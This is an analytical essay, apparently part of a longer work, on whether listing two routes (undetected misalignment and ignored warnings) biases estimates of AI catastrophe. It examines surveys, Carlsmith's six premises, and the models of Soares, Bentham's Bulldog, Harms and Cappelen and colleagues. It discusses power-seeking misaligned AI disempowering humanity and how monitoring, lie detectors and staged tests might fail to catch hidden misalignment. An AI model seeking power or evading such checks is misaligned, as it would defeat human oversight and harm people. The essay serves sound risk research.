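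People can underestimate the risk even more when there are many decisions over many years. In the earlier example of ten independent decisions, each has a 5% risk, but the chance of at least one dangerous deployment is 40%. Someone whose guess stays close to 5% would badly underestimate it, and going through the decisions one by one would help. The same bias makes people overestimate the chance that several things all happen. A reader could therefore underestimate the chance of a dangerous deployment and still overestimate the chance of catastrophe, which also requires several other things to go wrong.

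If someone's estimate rises after they list the two routes, the rise could be inflation or the correction of an estimate that was too low. Correction is more likely if they can name a possibility they had left out, as a doctor might who had not considered appendicitis, or if they have calculated something they had previously guessed. The rise is harder to justify if they had already considered both routes and learned nothing new about either.

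### Surveys of AI researchers

A similar inconsistency appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. In another, they asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI systems.

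The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet the median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. Grace and colleagues had found the same two medians in their 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. A third version of the question, added in 2023, limited the first to the next 100 years, and its median answer was also 5%.

Different researchers answered each version, so none of them necessarily contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have had similar views. Only a minority of the researchers contacted took part, which could make both medians unrepresentative but wouldn't explain the gap between them. Medians exaggerate small differences when many people choose round numbers like 5% and 10%. In 2023 the means were closer, at about 16% and 19%.

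In *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993) studied this kind of error by giving people short descriptions and asking them to rank categories by probability. Some categories contained others, as South America contains Brazil. People who rank Brazil above South America may be judging how well the description fits a Brazilian. Losing control of AI may likewise fit people's picture of an AI catastrophe better than the vaguer "AI advances" does.

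Some researchers may also have read the second question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans couldn't control AI. That would be like answering with a, the chance of deployment if nobody recognises the misalignment, when asked for the chance that nobody recognises it and the AI is deployed. Either way, the survey named only one cause, so the result isn't an example of unpacking. But it does suggest that a question about hidden misalignment alone could get a higher answer than one about deployment by any route.

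The form of the answer can affect people's estimates even more than the description of the event. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which one group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die. Their average answer was 393. Another group was told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. The actual rate was about 1 per 100,000. If two surveys of AI risk asked for answers in different forms, a difference this large could easily hide any effect of listing the two routes.

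### An experiment on the two routes

None of these studies asked people about hidden misalignment and ignored warnings, so they can't show how much listing this pair changes an estimate. An experiment could measure this directly. Participants would read that an AI company has finished a system that is in fact dangerously misaligned and must decide whether to deploy it. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of six groups.

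| Group | What participants estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | The chance that the company deploys the system |
| 2 | The chance that it deploys the system, either without recognising the misalignment or despite recognising it |
| 3 | The chance that it deploys the system without recognising the misalignment |
| 4 | The chance that it deploys the system despite recognising the misalignment |
| 5 | The chance that it holds the system back, either because it recognises the misalignment or for another reason |
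| 6 | h, a and b, one at a time |

Every group would need the same definition of recognition, such as believing that the system is more likely than not to be dangerously misaligned. The difference between group 1's and group 2's answers measures the effect of naming the routes. If the answers of groups 3 and 4 add up to more than group 2's, people give the parts too much weight when they judge them separately. If group 3's answer is higher than group 1's, the experiment reproduces the inconsistency in the survey of AI researchers. Subtracting group 5's answer from 100% shows whether spelling out the other outcome lowers the estimate of deployment. Group 6's answers, combined as h·a + (1 − h)·b, give the probability implied by people's own assumptions.

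If answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the researchers would need about 270 people per group, or about 1,600 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 points. The sample should include both AI researchers and members of the public, since the effect may depend on how familiar people are with the arguments.

A second stage could help show whether listing the routes corrects people's estimates or inflates them. New participants would answer group 1's question and write down every reason they had considered. A random half would then read about the two routes while the other half reread the original question, and everyone would answer again. If the list raised estimates only among people who had left out one of the routes, it would probably be correcting their estimates by reminding them of something they had missed. If it raised estimates just as much among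 people who had already written down both routes, it would probably be inflating those estimates.

Even then, nobody would know the right answer for AI. The researchers could ask the same questions about a game in which some participants act as company managers and decide whether to sell products after seeing imperfect test results. They would know which products were faulty, what each manager believed, and which products were sold or held back. Other participants would estimate how often managers sold faulty products, with or without the two routes named in the question. Comparing their estimates with the actual rate would show whether naming the routes made people more accurate, at least in the game.

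## Has the two-route structure inflated published estimates?

When an estimate combines separate probabilities, we can change the ones that depend on hidden misalignment and ignored warnings and see how much the total changes. Other estimates are single overall judgments, so we can't calculate how much the two routes contributed to them. Most of the estimates built from parts multiply a chain of steps, which may have made them too low rather than too high.

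### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Each is the probability of one premise, given that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
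| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Both routes make premise 3 more likely, and premise 4 depends partly on people ignoring earlier warnings.

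If premise 4 were certain, the total would be 8%. If premise 3 were certain too, it would be 20%, which is the highest total someone could reach by believing the worst about developers while accepting Carlsmith's other four numbers. This ceiling is generous, because premise 3 also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which neither route affects.

If the estimate is inflated, the 40% for premise 3 is too high. In the earlier example, mistakenly using two values of h raised the probability of deployment by half, from 0.54 to 0.81. If the 40% were inflated by the same proportion, the correct figure would be 27% and the total would be 3.4%. Nothing suggests that Carlsmith made this mistake. He gave the 40% as one judgment about the whole premise, not a sum of two routes, and allowed for things that discourage deployment, such as regulation, legal liability and the danger to the decision-makers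 themselves.

An error of less than two percentage points is also small compared with Carlsmith's own uncertainty. Low and high guesses for the premises gave total probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and on which considerations came to mind.

By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%, without new figures for the premises. Even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, the old figures for the other premises would give a total just under 10%, so at least one of those later premises must have become more likely, unless the increase came from scenarios outside the argument. Premise 5 is a good candidate. Carlsmith had told Nate Soares of plans to perhaps revise it, because a world where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may well be one where AI can go on to take over. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80%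 would by itself double the total, without any change in views about deployment.

### Other people's numbers for the same premises

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment had a group of superforecasters put their own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave much higher numbers. Soares's are higher still, though *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes them as off the cuff. The table shows how each total would change if the probability of premise 3 were a third lower, which would correct a mistake like the one above, and how it would change if premises 3 and 4 were both certain.

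| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | All six multiplied | Premise 3 cut by a third | Premises 3 and 4 certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (medians) | 58% | 25% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 40% | 65% | 5% | 3.4% | 20% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 30% | 20% | 44% |
| Soares | 90% | 95% | 69% | 46% | 81% |

The highest total is over 300 times the lowest, so an error of one half in premise 3 could explain very little of the disagreement. Correcting it would lower high totals the most in absolute terms, taking 23 percentage points off Soares's and less than a tenth of a point off the superforecasters'.

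The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about premise 3. Multiplying premises 3 and 4 gives 14.5% for them and 26% for Carlsmith, less than a twofold difference. The gap is much larger for premises 5 and 6. The superforecasters gave these 5% and 40%, which multiply to 2%, compared with Carlsmith's 38%. Persuading them that companies would deploy every dangerous system would therefore hardly raise their estimate. Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, so some of the gap isn't about forecasting.

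When Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six premises were true, the median answer was 1%, five times what the separate medians imply. This looks like evidence that multiplying steps makes estimates too low, but medians don't have to multiply, even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people judge two premises:

| | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
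| Ann | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Ben | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Cara | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 1%, but the median for both together is 9%. With other numbers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median product. To find out whether the format lowered the superforecasters' estimates, we would have to compare each person's direct answer with the product of that person's six numbers. Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether the two differed.

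The superforecasters also answered a question with fewer steps. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than either earlier figure. The question with fewer steps got a higher estimate, but it also covered an extra 130 years, which could easily account for the difference.

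### When more steps mean a lower number

Yudkowsky, who named the multiple-stage fallacy, divides it into three parts, according to Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). First, people don't adjust the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier steps have happened. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so each added step pulls the total down.

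Soares argues that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will assign each step a probability of about 50%, so six steps come to about 1.5% and three steps to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that the multi-step format produced most of it.

In a well-known example, the forecaster Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination by dividing the contest into stages. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably a strong campaigner and will probably survive the rest. Carlsmith's answer is to add a separate step for this hidden factor, the probability that Trump is a strong campaigner. An estimate of the deployment step could likewise start with the probability that companies are racing, as in the example with a racing world and a calm one.

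Carlsmith also points out that some claims do require many things to be true. For example, the chance that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery, should be tiny. An argument with too few steps can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold.

Soares's and Carlsmith's numbers are mixed evidence about the fallacy. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises instead of six. Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, compared with 69% from the six. He was on guard against the fallacy but still got a lower number from more steps. Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions, whereas guessing 50% for every premise would have made the three-premise result eight times the six-premise one. This is weak evidence against the fallacy, because Carlsmith had grown used to thinking in six premises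 and had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

The fallacy could matter at least as much as inflation from the two routes. If each of Carlsmith's first five premises should have been a tenth higher, for example 44% instead of 40%, the overall probability would be 8.3%. These five small underestimates would more than cancel the effect of an estimate for premise 3 that was 1.5 times the correct value.

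### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. The Bulldog lists five things that could prevent this, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI that acts on its own (10%).
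- Ordinary training makes it safe enough (70%).
- Better safety methods do (70%).
- People shut it down after a near miss (60%).
- It turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

The 0.4 in this calculation combines two possibilities that resemble the two routes. Either there is no near miss, so people get no clear warning, or there is one and they don't respond well enough. Bentham's Bulldog gives no separate figures for these, but an 80% chance of a near miss and a 75% chance of an adequate response if one occurs would give the same total (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4). The table shows the total for other values.

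| Chance of a near miss | Chance of an adequate response | Chance that this safeguard fails | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 75% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 4.1% |
| Any | 0% | 100% | 6.5% |

However pessimistic someone is about warnings, the estimate can't exceed 6.5%, because the other four numbers multiply to that. It can still be inflated within that limit. A careless writer might assume a 50% chance of a near miss when arguing that there will be no warning, but an 80% chance when arguing that people will ignore one. If the chance of ignoring a near miss is 25%, the safeguard would then seem to fail 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25). The estimate would be 4.5%, higher than if the writer had used either value consistently. Bentham's Bulldog avoids this mistake by giving one number for the whole safeguard.

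Hidden misalignment could also defeat the better safety methods, such as reading an AI's written reasoning, building lie detectors, and staging situations in which it thinks it could get away with misbehaving. If such methods were certain to fail and people were certain not to respond to a near miss, the estimate would be about 22%. As with Carlsmith's estimate, survival remains more likely than not even under the worst assumptions about both routes, because the remaining steps are uncertain too.

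In a 2026 reply, Harms argues that the Bulldog commits all three parts of the multiple-stage fallacy. One complaint is that the Bulldog counts some safeguards twice. The Bulldog expects better methods to work partly because an AI can be rewarded for good behaviour, but that stage of the estimate already assumes that this kind of training has failed. Its failure would also suggest that the problem is hard. If the chance that better methods fail were therefore 60% instead of 30%, the estimate would double to 5.2%. Counting safeguards twice makes the estimate too low, whereas counting the same launch under both routes makes it too high.

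Harms also objects that the near-miss step requires an AI powerful enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch it and shut it down. The step also requires the AI to do something frightening, and people to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five events had an 80% chance, all five would happen only 33% of the time, and the Bulldog's estimate would rise to 4.4%.

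The objection about double counting is convincing, but the list of five conditions is less so because it uses the format that Harms criticises. People who have noticed a danger and united against it are more likely to win and to agree on a ban afterwards, so some of the later steps should have a probability well above 80%. Harms knowingly uses the Bulldog's own method against the Bulldog to show that 60% is far from obvious.

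Harms shows that dividing an argument into steps can also raise an estimate. Suppose we put humanity's chance of surviving AI at 99% for each of the next hundred years because that sounds modest. The chance that AI kills everyone within the century is then 63%. So we can't tell which way an estimate is biased from the number of steps alone. We also need to know whether each step is a condition for the disaster or a separate opportunity for it.

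Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, and replied that the five probabilities are explicitly conditional and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms would prefer to ask only whether we will build superintelligence and whether things will be fine if we do. That would remove the double counting, but the answer to the second question would combine the detection of danger, the response to it and everything else in one number, so no one could check how the two routes had affected it.

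### Soares's list of what must go right

In 2022, Soares put the chance that AGI brings ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Soares argued that survival requires many things to go right, in reply to people who said that ruin must require a long series of unlucky events. The 16 requirements Soares listed concern the state of the world, the technical work, and the organisation that builds the AI. For example, researchers must see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, and governments must not get in the way.

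The two routes appear here as two requirements for survival. People inside the organisation must be able to detect warning signs, and they may need a great deal of influence to make anyone act on them.

Soares didn't give a probability for each requirement, but suppose each of the 16 has an independent 85% chance of being met. All of them would then be met only 7% of the time, so the chance of ruin would be 93%. Dropping any two requirements, such as the two about warnings, would lower this only to 90%, because the other 14 would still all have to be met.

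The requirements are not independent, though. An organisation careful enough to detect warning signs is probably also careful about leaks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will be competent and have a 97% chance of meeting each requirement, and an 80% chance that they will be less competent and have an 82% chance of meeting each. The average chance of meeting each requirement is still 85%, but the chance of ruin is now 84%. If all the requirements were met together or not at all, the chance of ruin would be 15%.

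Soares raises this objection and accepts that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's competence. Soares adds that some can substitute for others; for example, a very good technical solution might make careful coordination unnecessary. Adding more items to the list therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that Soares is wrong about human competence. This is a fair defence, but it means the figure of over 90% comes from a judgment about competence and not from the list.

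Carlsmith made a related point about a shorter list, Soares's illustration in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research community is competent. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival is 22.5% likely. Carlsmith replied that most of the dispute is about whether survival needs all three. If there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, and humanity would then survive half the time, the chance of survival rises to about 31%.

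Lifland agreed with Soares that breaking the path to catastrophe into steps makes people too optimistic. The world is safe only once *no* developer will deploy a system that disempowers humanity, and Lifland thinks people lose sight of this when they picture one particular system going wrong. Carlsmith accepted that the report could have stressed this more, but thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI. Lifland's own 30% estimate came from Carlsmith's six premises, so using the format doesn't always lead to a low number.

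Other readers were less convinced by Soares. One complained that the list states what must happen without arguing that it must. Soares had cited the American government's poor response to COVID as evidence of incompetence, and this reader replied that the defence department, which seems more competent, would probably handle a threat from AI. Another pointed out that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity without stating this as a premise. A third returned to the question of ignored warnings, and thought the argument left out the possibility of warning shots followed by a huge effort to prevent disaster. Given the world's response to the pandemic, Soares regards hope for such an effort as wishful thinking.

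### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also work backwards from survival in *AI Survival Stories*, but unlike Soares they treat each way of surviving as enough by itself. They describe four ways. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science is too hard or because people ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, it might not have the goal of destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that does. They estimate the chance of destruction by asking how likely each way is to fail, given that the ones before it have failed.

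Both routes are ways for the last story to fail, since it requires people to detect dangerous systems and disable them. With invented numbers, suppose detection has a 70% chance of working, and people who detect the danger have a 70% chance of disabling the system. The story then fails 51% of the time. If each of the other three stories has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 0.125 × 0.51, or about 6.4%. Even if detection or response were certain to fail, the chance would be only 12.5%.

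Ignored warnings could also prevent a ban on AI research, because Cappelen and colleagues think the best chance of one may come after an accident. If people have already failed to ban the research after serious accidents, they may be less likely to disable a profitable system later. The second probability has to allow for this, and it can, because Cappelen and colleagues estimate it by supposing that earlier safeguards have failed.

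Estimates from this kind of model depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Someone with no idea whether any of the four stories will succeed might give each a 50% chance, which makes destruction 6.25% likely. Someone equally ignorant might instead give a 20% chance to each of five outcomes, destruction and the four kinds of survival, which makes destruction over three times as likely. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that for someone indifferent between the possibilities, the relations between the layers of safety make destruction more likely than it first appears.

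Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that the estimate is too high if the list leaves out a way of surviving. For example, safe superhuman AI systems might hold the dangerous ones in check. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because catastrophe could also happen in ways that don't satisfy all its premises. Dung recommends using both methods.

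In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. You might miss a reason, but it would be strange if your friend stayed away for one you hadn't thought of. This comparison is reassuring only if we understand the future of AI about as well as we understand why people miss parties. Even experience may not be enough, since professional mechanics who saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start gave too little weight to the causes it left out.

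Both bounds also depend on their input probabilities. If someone overestimates how often companies will deploy dangerous systems, Carlsmith's method can give a "lower bound" that is higher than the true risk.

### Overall judgments

Many of the best-known figures come with no calculation to correct. These include Carlsmith's estimate of above 10%, Soares's of above 90%, and most answers to surveys of AI researchers. According to Harms, Yudkowsky avoids giving a specific probability of catastrophe, partly because his estimates have been so unstable.

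Hearing about both routes may have influenced people's risk estimates, perhaps without their knowing it. We can't tell from the size of an estimate whether this happened. A high estimate could come from beliefs about how hard alignment is or how easily AI could defeat humanity, and someone who says 1% might have said 0.5% without hearing about the second route.

If a catastrophe requires someone to deploy a dangerous system, anyone whose overall judgment is that a catastrophe is 90% likely must think such a deployment is at least 90% likely. For a single dangerous system, with h = 0.5 and a = 1, b must then be at least 0.8, so companies would have to go ahead in at least four out of five cases where they recognised the danger. That would be a very pessimistic view of companies, and it is fair to ask for evidence.

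With more than one decision, the commitment is much weaker. If companies make ten independent decisions about dangerous systems, about a 21% chance of deployment at each is enough to make at least one deployment 90% likely. With h = 0.5, hidden misalignment alone could produce that 21% chance if companies deployed about 41% of the systems whose danger they missed, even if they never ignored a warning. Some catastrophes might also involve neither route. When Carlsmith asked which scenarios the three-premise version leaves out, Soares mainly had in mind dangerous systems that gain influence without anyone choosing to deploy them.
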